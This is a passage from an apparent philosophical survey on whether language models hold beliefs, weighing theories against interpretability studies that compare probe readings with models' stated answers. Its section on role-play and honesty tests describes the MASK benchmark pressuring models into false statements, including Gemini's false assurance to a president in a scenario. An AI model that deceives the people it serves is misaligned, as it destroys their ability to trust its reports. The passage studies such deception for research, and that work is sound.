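The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) defends a broad version of the theory in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He describes a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees a pair, and think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. In his view, having the belief consists only of having enough of these dispositions across a wide range of situations. He compares belief with extraversion.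 An extravert's brain explains why she behaves as she does, but someone with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted.

For Schwitzgebel, what a person says is one part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief, along with what she wears and feels. Dennett also defined basic belief by dispositions, but he used a separate name, "opinion", for commitments to sentences. Because Schwitzgebel counts both words and conduct as part of belief, he needs an account of people whose words and conduct don't match.

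Schwitzgebel's main example, in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), is Daniel, a graduate student who says sincerely and passionately that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as engineers and professors. But he defers to doctors and lawyers without thinking, and his efforts to be nice to restaurant staff come across as forced. Frankish would probably say of Daniel, as of Jo, that he has made a commitment that competes with an older belief. Schwitzgebel says that Daniel is somewhere between believing and not believing, just as a person who is brave in some ways and cowardly in others is neither simply brave nor simply a coward.

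He recommends the word "judgment" for what Daniel endorses on reflection. This differs from a two-level theory because Daniel's dispositions don't divide neatly into fair words and biased conduct. Daniel tips generously as a matter of policy, and he sometimes feels real admiration when he stops to hear about the obstacles a poor person has overcome. He can also lecture a housekeeper condescendingly about class prejudice. If many people are like this, sorting their dispositions into two levels will misdescribe them.

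Schwitzgebel also explains why two levels seem natural. We ascribe beliefs both to report what someone would say and to predict what they will do. Usually one ascription serves both purposes, since a student who believes that class starts at two will say so and turn up then. No single ascription serves both purposes for Daniel. If a friend asks whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, he says yes, but his grandmother tells him that he certainly doesn't act that way. On this account, the word "belief" has two uses, but Daniel may still have only one, rather muddled, state of mind.

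Because this theory counts conscious experiences among the dispositions, a system without any experience could be a borderline believer at best. Schwitzgebel therefore defines *belief\**, which leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model has a belief\* if it consistently states the claim when asked, often relies on it to answer other relevant questions, rarely denies it or says it doesn't know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this until it meets contrary evidence. In March 2025 he thought that models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for the element two places to the right of manganese, answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. That model is now out of date, and we can't judge from one mistake how consistent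 models are overall.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this kind of consistency. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and assessed one player. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

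For each case, the researchers asked sixteen questions, each in its own prompt. Three asked how likely the claim was, as a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely" or a range. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. Four gave a probability threshold, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss a true case than to raise a false alarm. The researchers matched the thresholds across the last three groups. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent. The same threshold applies if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

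They then tested whether a single hidden number for each case, *z*, could account for all sixteen answers. This number lies between 0 and 1 and plays the part of the model's credence. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* × log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

Here *P* is the probability that the model says yes, and *α* and *β* are constants for each question. Since *β* has to be positive, a higher credence always makes a yes more likely. The two constants determine the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and *β* determines how sharply its answers change around that point. Suppose that credence is 0.2. If *β* is 4, the model says yes 4 per cent of the time at a credence of 0.1 and 90 per cent of the time at 0.3. If *β* is 0.5, the figures are 40 and 57 per cent, so the credence makes little difference. Without some such restriction on how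 credences translate into answers, any behaviour would pass the test, because a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is flexible enough.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. One of their measures, the concordance index, is roughly how often the prediction puts two cases with different answers in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

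The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it may not be useful to think of early models as having beliefs, but that doing so works well for highly capable recent ones. Wording also affected the weaker models more. They often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the answer to one question about probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The researchers could also accurately predict these models' decisions on a subject or style of question they had left out when estimating the constants.

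They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers. If the probability reports had expressed one state and the decisions another, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference.

This is good evidence against two sets of beliefs in the experiment, but a second set had little chance to appear there. Every prompt included an instruction to write out the reasoning first, and every decision was just an option that the model wrote down, with no patient screened as a result. Frankish would attribute all sixteen answers to explicit reasoning, where a two-level theory also predicts that they will agree. If researchers asked Daniel sixteen questions about respect and never watched him in a restaurant, one number might also fit his answers very well.

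The result also doesn't show what happens inside the model. The model might store a credence and consult it for each question, or it might assess the case anew each time and reach similar answers because the evidence is the same. A spreadsheet that calculated a risk score for kidney disease and compared it with each threshold would pass the medical part of the test perfectly. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They take no position on whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state, but point out that with a precise description of the behaviour, researchers know what a mechanism would have to explain.

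A further experiment suggests that a model's credence forms partly as it writes and isn't simply stored in the weights. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. This fits a single belief that changes with thought, but it also fits Dennett's picture of someone who weighs the pros and cons and then leaps.

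### Whether a model's internals can show what it believes

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also start from behaviour but draw a much bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. They observe that it answers people's questions. Answering correctly is normally evidence of knowledge, and knowledge normally comes with beliefs and other mental states. They treat a model's answers as strong evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. Similarly, seeing a man standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer, though he might be innocent.

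Cappelen and Dever give much less weight to evidence from inside a model. If researchers look for a mechanism of reasoning and don't find one, the model may still be reasoning, because whether something is following a rule may depend partly on facts outside it. Finding a mechanism doesn't settle how the model thinks either. Suppose researchers study a network that identifies animals in pictures. They find the image that most activates one part of it and say, "That's the snout of a dog." The image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the description. Cappelen and Dever add that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, it wouldn't follow that she was representing Argentina.

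Both examples show only correlations. In the Dallas experiment, researchers instead swapped one internal pattern for another, and the answer changed to match. They could tell what the pattern did from its effect on the answer, without having to say what it looked like. If activating the Argentina-shaped neurons made the woman answer questions about Aristotle with facts about Buenos Aires, we would have some reason to think the neurons represented Argentina after all.

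Cappelen and Dever allow that such findings, combined with philosophical argument, could support conclusions about thought, so their position is weaker than their title, "Why Mechanistic Interpretability Can't Help Us Discover Mental States of LLMs", suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein combine the two by testing the experimental results against philosophical theories of representation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise recommends interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour together, in terms of attitudes such as belief and subjective probability.

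More seriously, they expect observation to tell us too much. They argue that people are extremely good at detecting minds, and would put the success rate well over 99 per cent. Even the vice-president of a company who unknowingly exchanged messages with ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, lost patience after four sentences. But recognising that something has beliefs is easier than knowing which beliefs it has. Liars, for example, often deceive people who rightly take them to have beliefs. At most, the argument shows that a model believes something, not that it believes what it says. Evidence from inside the model may help answer that second question.

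### When the word "belief" fits

Murray Shanahan is often cited as a sceptic. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he warned that the better models mimic human language, the more likely people are to see them as more human than they are, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage this. Some readers took him to mean that a model just predicts the next token and therefore can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies having meant this. In the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" and avoids claims about what belief really is.

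Shanahan answers with a hierarchy of systems, in which the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step up. At the bottom is the bare model, which does nothing until someone builds a program around it. He accepts that it encodes knowledge but finds talk of its beliefs misleading. A chatbot at least behaves, and it is natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a paper you have never heard of. But he wouldn't yet say that a simple chatbot has beliefs in the full sense, because if you ask it whether a nearby pot is full of water, it can't go and look. Above the chatbot are systems that take in images, then those that can fetch web pages or run code, and then those that control a robot or a figure in a virtual world.

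So Shanahan belongs only partly with those who think that both levels are empty. The coding agent ranks fairly high in his hierarchy because it can open the invoice code to see why a test failed, whereas the chatbot couldn't check the pot. But no second kind of belief appears at any step in the hierarchy. Each new ability brings the system closer to the situations in which people ordinarily use the single word "belief".

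### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Yet what she said seems to be false, so her intention helps determine what she said, even when another interpretation would be more reasonable. They apply the same reasoning to pronouns, to words like "tall" and then to all words, because a string of letters has no meaning until people use it under a particular set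 of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about the trunk of a car in Britain.

The intentions at issue in the second premise can be implicit, so a speaker need not be able to put them into words. Sita's intention is implicit in that her thought about the animal explains what she says. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack even implicit intentions. A model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat is in question, it is trained only to predict tokens, and it picks each token partly at random. Its outputs seem meaningful because readers give them a meaning, as they would if an ant happened to trace the sentence about the bat in the sand. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn truths from it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already suggested that a chatbot's words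 have no literal meaning, only a meaning within a kind of make-believe.

If this is right, a stated answer can't express an opinion, because it gives the model no true or false sentence to be committed to. The model would also have almost no basic beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if models have any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about the statistics of tokens.

Critics of the first premise argue that a word can get its meaning from the community that uses it. Suppose Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, but Lucy has still said something about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Perhaps a model can refer to people in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone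 who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the second premise.

That premise is harder to defend. The calculation begins with the same numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but the later activations also reflect the surrounding text, so they differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. The paper's own definitions also count against the premise. They describe implicit beliefs as systems of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with their properties, and implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour. Llama 2's map of places and the Dallas experiment are evidence that models have something of both kinds.

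Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that any set of numbers has infinitely many possible interpretations. They make a similar point about the word "and", whose logical rules have the same structure as a simple electrical circuit. But patterns of brain activity also have many possible interpretations. They would therefore need to identify something that gives Sita's thoughts their meaning and that a model couldn't have. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, adds that the concepts of belief and desire depend less on how a system is built than some other mental concepts do. If so, correctly explaining how a model processes tokens doesn't by itself make it wrong to say that the model believes something.

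### Quasi-belief

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes the term *quasi-belief*, which researchers can use without settling these disputes. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Dennett and others who share his approach define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that we can then say Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without deciding whether it has beliefs like ours.

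The term is useful for practical questions. A programmer might ask whether a coding agent quasi-believes that the shop's software runs on Linux, since this affects which commands it will try. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could ask this too, because they agree that people can interpret a model's outputs. The term is also more neutral than belief\*, which sets aside only the question of consciousness.

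Chalmers thinks that quasi-beliefs belong to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the underlying models. The experiment with different pieces of reasoning gives this some support, since two conversations with the same model about the same patient can end with different credences.

The definition of quasi-belief refers to behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether there are two levels. If a coding agent says that a program is safe and then takes elaborate precautions before running it, we still have to decide how to interpret the agent. We could also define a quasi-opinion, which a system has if it behaves as though it were committed to a sentence. We would then ask whether models have quasi-opinions as well as quasi-beliefs, and whether the two ever conflict.

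### Predictions that separate the views

If a model has one set of beliefs, the credence that Smolin and Wilder inferred from its answers should also predict what it does when nobody is asking it questions. Suppose researchers put the model in charge of a simulated clinic, where it orders tests itself and doesn't write out its reasoning. On the one-level view, its stated probabilities should predict which patients get a test. A two-level account allows for a second credence that affects the orders more than the statements. On Schwitzgebel's view, there may be conflicts, but we shouldn't expect them to divide neatly into talk on one side and action on the other.

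The views also differ over how committing to a claim affects a model's later reasoning. On a two-level account like Frankish's, the commitment should affect that reasoning even if it adds no evidence. If there is only one set of beliefs, the model's earlier statement should affect its reasoning only as far as it gives the model a reason to change its credence.

The crucial cases for Cappelen and Dever's view are those in which evidence from a model's activations conflicts with what an observer concludes from conversation. If conversation is as good a guide to a model's mind as they think, that evidence should rarely overturn a careful observer's conclusion. On a two-level account, it should do so more often, especially when training or instructions have given the model a reason to say something other than what it believes.

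Shanahan's hierarchy suggests that giving a system a camera or tools should make all talk of its beliefs more appropriate. On a two-level account, these additions should mainly enrich its basic beliefs, and it could still lack opinions if it had no way to keep a commitment.

Researchers should also be able to test the claim that models lack implicit intentions. They could have a model read a passage about caves and write that there is a bat in the window, then replace its internal pattern for the animal with the one for the sports equipment. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, no such pattern should determine which bat the sentence is about. If the model switches from describing wings to describing a wooden handle, an internal state helps determine which bat its sentence is about, much as Sita's thought does for hers.

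## Do stated answers and internal representations come apart?

In a two-level theory, the levels must be able to conflict. In Frankish's example, both Jo's commitment to impartiality and her bias are needed to explain how she chooses a builder. If a person's opinions always matched her basic beliefs, one set would be enough to predict everything she did, and the same is true of a language model. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number could account for a model's answers to sixteen questions, but they compared outputs only with other outputs. Comparing a model's outputs with its activations might still reveal a second level.

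Not every mismatch is a conflict, though. Suppose a man says that the milk is fresh but sniffs it before he pours. He may doubt what he says, or he may not have been listening to the question, or he may say yes to everything or sniff all milk out of habit. Before calling this a conflict, we would want to know that he would give the same answer if we worded the question differently, and that he sniffs because he has doubts about this milk. For a model, likewise, the answer and the activations should concern the same claim at the same point in the text. The mismatch should remain when the wording and the form of the answer change, and the internal state should affect the model's behavior in some of the ways a belief would.

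### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report an apparently large mismatch between a model's answers and its activations. They gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. In half the problems it did. In the other half, a single edit had broken the inference, usually by adding or removing a negation. The model answered yes every time, so it got exactly half right. Yet a probe on its activations distinguished the two kinds of problem with an AUC of 0.96. Like Smolin and Wilder's concordance index, the AUC measures how often a pair is ranked correctly, in this case how often the probe scores a valid problem above an invalid one. Guessing would score 0.5.

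It is tempting to say that the model knew the answers and didn't tell. But the researchers also looked at the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens just before the program picks one. They calculated a margin:

*m* = score for "yes" − score for "no"

The model answers yes whenever *m* is above 0. It was above 0 for all 1,200 problems, so the model always answered yes, but *m* was usually higher when the conclusion was valid (AUC 0.89). When Villuri and colleagues replaced the cut-off of 0 with one estimated from other problems, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Showing the model four worked examples did about as well, mainly because it lowered the average margin to the cut-off.

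Turning a graded margin into a yes resembles moving from a credence to an assent. But here a fixed threshold determines the answer, and a misplaced threshold doesn't give the model a second belief that conflicts with the first. Most of the difference between the model's stated answers and its internal representations resembles a general tendency to say yes, whatever the question.

The probe still beat the margin by 0.08 in the smallest model and by about 0.01 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the largest that Villuri and colleagues tested. Logic doesn't account for all of the probe's success. When they removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, presumably because many of the edited conclusions sounded implausible.

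Chance can also produce a mismatch, because programs usually pick tokens partly at random. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked two models about records in their prompts, such as whether an equipment log contained more than five warnings, and measured which answer each model favoured before the program picked one. The models mostly favoured the true answer, but when the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. A single false reply may therefore not reflect even the answer the model is disposed to give.

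### Three games with hidden information

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared the activations, statements and actions of three open models in the same situations. The models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played games in which a player has to work out something she can't see and then act on it.

In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B simultaneously. The prompt gives the payoffs and the earlier rounds, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent plays A. The next game is a form of poker in which three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet over up to three rounds. The last is The Chameleon, a party game in which three of the four players know a secret word and everyone gives a one-word clue to it. The fourth player, the chameleon, has to blend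 in and guess the word while the others try to identify the chameleon.

Sobotka and colleagues measured what they call internal beliefs by training linear probes to predict the hidden fact from the model's activations at the last token before it chose its move. They measured stated beliefs by giving the model the same information and asking it directly, for example, which card another player was most likely to hold. The probes were more accurate in four of the five comparisons: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by switching alone), the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The stated answers were more accurate for the secret word. But the researchers didn't train a probe for that comparison and only checked which candidate word's stored representation the activations most resembled, so we can conclude little from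 this exception.

These probes might have done the inference themselves, for instance by counting how often the opponent played A, like a probe that works out an Othello board from a list of moves. Sobotka and colleagues therefore trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe may have done little more than count there. But the predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium, or on which of two described types the opponent belonged to. The probe did well above chance on both, and neither is a simple weighted sum of the observations, so the model must have done some of the inference. The researchers ran this control only with Llama and only in the simplest game, so we don't know how the probes for the poker card and the chameleon's identity would have fared.

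Versions of Qwen3 that had not been trained to please users showed the same gap between stated answers and internal representations in most cases, so that training is not the main cause of the gap.

The internal estimates also had weaknesses. With the larger models, probes identified the opponent's type more than 75 per cent of the time when this took one step of inference, but less than 65 per cent of the time when it took two. The estimates also responded less well to evidence as a game went on. If one type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63, each play of A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Llama's internal estimates moved by about the right amount early in a game, but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.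 Stated beliefs followed the evidence less well than internal estimates at the start, and they also got worse.

Whether the difference between two estimates matters to a player depends on the payoffs. Suppose action A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 3 and 5. If the opponent plays A with probability 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points for A and 3.6 for B. If the probability is 0.4, it is 3.6 for A and 4.2 for B. So if a model's activations pointed to 0.7 while it said 0.4, the two estimates would favor different actions, and the model might act on either estimate or on neither.

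For the simplest game, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best move given each internal belief. That move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama, acting on the internal belief would have captured 96.2 per cent of the possible improvement. Llama's actual play got 34.4 per cent of the way from random choice to the best possible play.

The 95 per cent figure is less striking than it sounds, because it counts gains of any size, and a model that gives even a small probability to the worse action loses a little on average. The researchers also drew the payoffs at random, so in about half the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. (For each of the opponent's moves, A beats B half the time, so one action is better in both cases with probability ¼ + ¼.) The sample prompt they print is such a game, with payoffs of 9.6 or 7.9 for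 B and 4.2 or 4.4 for A. A player doesn't need a belief about the opponent to choose well there, so a bad choice isn't a failure to use one. Llama also tended to pick the letter A, even when the prompt listed B first.

Acting on the stated beliefs would have raised payoffs too, so the models seem to make poor use of both their stated and their internal beliefs. Their poor play isn't evidence that they follow the stated beliefs instead of the internal ones.

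In one version of the game, Llama played better as its internal belief about the opponent's type became less accurate. Probes were least accurate when working out the type took three steps, yet Llama chose the best move 94 per cent of the time in that case. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have chosen an action directly from the past moves and the payoffs, without representing the type at all.

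They also pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a particular belief. In about 70 per cent of trials of the simplest game (chance would give 50), this moved play towards what it would have been if the belief were true. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the rate was about chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt affected the models' choices more strongly and reduced the preference for the letter A, but it didn't consistently earn them more points. This is some evidence that a claim in words influences a model more than the same information in its activations. However, the researchers had supplied the sentence, so it was more like a premise given to the model than one it had adopted.

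The researchers could examine only the stated beliefs of commercial models, because they couldn't see the models' activations. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every case. GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't write out its reasoning, would have gained by acting on its stated beliefs in 8.5 per cent of games with two actions and 28.1 per cent of games with three.

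### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

In the games, a model has to work something out from the prompt. Other researchers have looked for facts that a model learned in training but doesn't state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this *hidden knowledge* an exact definition. For any question, they pair each right answer with each plausible wrong one and calculate

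*K* = (pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a clearly higher *K* than every method based on outputs, the model has hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's *K* was 40 per cent higher on average, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama 3 8B to 57 per cent higher for Gemma 2 9B.

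One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Matching each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones made eight pairs. Gemma's probability of producing each answer was higher for the right answer in three of the pairs. Its probability of saying "True" when asked whether each answer was correct was higher for the right answer in five, and the probe's score was higher in all eight. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it.

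Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is good, but it counts against treating hidden knowledge as a second level of belief. A woman who can't think of an actor's name, but recognises it as soon as a friend says it, is having trouble recalling something she knows, and doesn't have two conflicting beliefs about who he is. Similarly, the probe works on activations that form after the model has read a proposed answer, so the model doesn't have to come up with the answer itself.

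Ranking the right answer first also doesn't amount to believing it. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465. A person with a credence of 0.465 would think the answer slightly more likely wrong than right, though the probe's score isn't Gemma's credence.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a larger gap, using questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence in the prompt at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35 and 52.5 per cent of the time. The activations clearly contain information that the answers don't reflect. But a reader can follow what a story implies without believing it, and the everyday answer may express the model's belief about the real world.

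*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written replies identified only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. However, AUC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while the 45.1 per cent is the share of hazards that the replies flagged. The model that always said yes, for example, ranked conclusions well but rejected none of the bad ones. We would need to know how likely Qwen was to give a warning in each case before concluding that its replies concealed a belief.

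### Available information and belief

Researchers train most of these probes on correct answers, so the probes find whatever in the activations best predicts those answers, which may not reflect what the model takes to be true.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared two measures for telling right answers from wrong ones in Qwen2-7B, one based on the model's activations and the other on the probability that it would call an answer true. They did about equally well on three ordinary sets of questions, but on a set built around common misconceptions, the internal measure scored 0.93 and the output measure 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to the model confidently asserting the misconceptions, so that its outputs reveal what it believes rather than what is correct. On this view, the more accurate measure is the worse guide to the model's beliefs. If a model says that lightning never strikes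 the same place twice and gives advice about sheltering on that basis, it believes the myth, even though a probe might detect that the sentence sounds like a popular saying.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, provides an even clearer example. He asked six open models, before and after further training, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, along with AI versions of each. On his measure, 0 means being unable to tell human and AI texts apart, and a negative score means getting them the wrong way round. For the newspaper texts, the probes had a median score of 2.66, while the answers of Qwen3 8B after further training scored −1.01.

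Yet a simple program that counted words did at least as well as the probes. The texts contained the information, so any system that read them would probably carry some of it. Similarly, when a doctor looks at an X-ray and misses a small fracture, the pattern on her retina contains the information that the bone is broken, but she doesn't believe it is.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the negative scores, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the texts. Several models leaned more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI ones. With the chat messages, most of the models with further training treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection relied more on verbs. These models seem to have had a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. Giving them sixteen labelled examples improved most of their scores, as we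 would expect if the problem was partly a mistake that evidence could correct. A false belief of this kind gives us no reason to suppose that the models also hold a true one at a deeper level.

Laubrock's other main test is harder to explain away. He asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, which can't be answered by counting words and takes some knowledge of where Bokaro is. In every model, probes of the activations classified the statements as true or false almost perfectly, but several base models, which had learned only to continue text, gave answers that didn't reflect whether the statements were true. Further training corrected the answers. These base models had the information but didn't use it when they answered. Whether they believed the right answer depends on whether they used the information for anything else.

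Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover when the model is choosing its move, and they say that it need not be a belief in the philosophers' sense. Herrmann and Levinstein would also require coherence, uniformity and use before calling it a belief. Sobotka and colleagues treat whether the model uses the estimate as a separate question, which their study of actions was meant to answer.

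One of their additional results is a problem for the idea that activations are the lower level and statements the upper one. They trained further probes to predict what the model would say if asked for its belief. Leaving aside the equilibrium, where the stated answers were too poor to be informative, these probes were more accurate than the ones trained to predict the truth. So the same activations contained both a good estimate of the hidden fact and the basis for a worse statement about it. A researcher finds one or the other depending on what she trains the probe to predict. The good estimate's presence in the activations is therefore not enough to make it the model's basic belief.

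### Reports made after the question

To learn what a model thinks, researchers add a question to the text, and the model computes new activations as it reads that question. Shkolnikov uses the name *deferred commitment* for the error of treating the stated answer as proof that the model had made up its mind before it read the question.

His main example is a guessing game. He showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so each model was in the same state every time, and no run could contain its own secret choice. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. But when he wrote in the prompt that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

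Luo and colleagues had used a similar game to study what they took to be a model's changing belief about its secret. They asked the model about the secret at different points in a conversation, and its answers drifted. Shkolnikov saw the same drift when no secret had been chosen and almost no drift when the prompt stated the secret, so asking the model had produced the supposed belief.

This objection is strong against treating a model's account of its past choices as a memory of them, but weaker against beliefs about facts. Nothing in the prompt or the weights determines which of ten numbers a model has chosen. But before anyone asks where Balzac married, the model's weights may already strongly favour Berdychiv. As with John and the sheep, the question may just put an existing disposition into words.

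The objection partly applies to the games. The internal estimate comes from just before the model moves, and the stated one comes after a different question, so the question itself may account for some of the gap. But Sobotka and colleagues could predict the stated beliefs from the activations at the moment of choice, which suggests that those beliefs were largely settled by then.

### Role-play and tests of honesty

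Even a well-timed answer can mislead if the model isn't speaking for itself. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the researchers told Google's Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When they gave it a more fanciful character and later told it to stop role-playing, it almost always said it was Gemini again. They conclude that the plain statement may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a model that contradicts what it said in an earlier conversation may be sincere both times.

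This creates a difficulty for the MASK benchmark, which pressures a model to say something false and compares its reply with what it says when asked neutrally. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a possible security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing how it snapped to attention. MASK would count this as dishonest. Yet when the researchers asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it often suggested AI safety research. Gemini may therefore have been writing a lie for a fictional character rather than trying to deceive the user.

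Even if we could exclude role-play, a test like MASK would still compare two outputs rather than two levels. Someone who knows where Balzac was married but says "Paris" to win a bet may have an opinion and a basic belief that agree, even though her statement expresses neither. Jo's case is different because she means what she says. She would say the same thing to anyone, so a test for changes in her answer would detect none. To find a model like Jo, researchers would have to look for one that gives the same answer with or without pressure but acts as if something else were true.

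## Which level governs what a model does?

In Frankish's theory, basic beliefs and desires drive everything a person does, and explicit commitments affect behavior through them. If a model's internal representations are its basic beliefs, changing them should change what the model does, even when its input text stays the same.

Changes to the words affect a language model only through its internal representations, whether or not it has beliefs, because it computes each token from activations. A researcher who edits a reasoning trace therefore changes the later activations too. So asking whether the text or the activations cause an action isn't much of a test. A better question is whether the representations that look like beliefs, such as one of where a locked door is, affect what the model does.

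### A key, a door and a goal

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model seemed to believe with what it did in a simple maze. The model, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text characters. At each step, the program showed it the whole grid and whether it had the key, but nothing about earlier steps. The model then wrote a reasoning trace and chose to go left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

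The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for every possible state of the game. The researchers took one reading at the end of the prompt, where they also forced the model to pick a move without reasoning, and another at the end of the reasoning trace.

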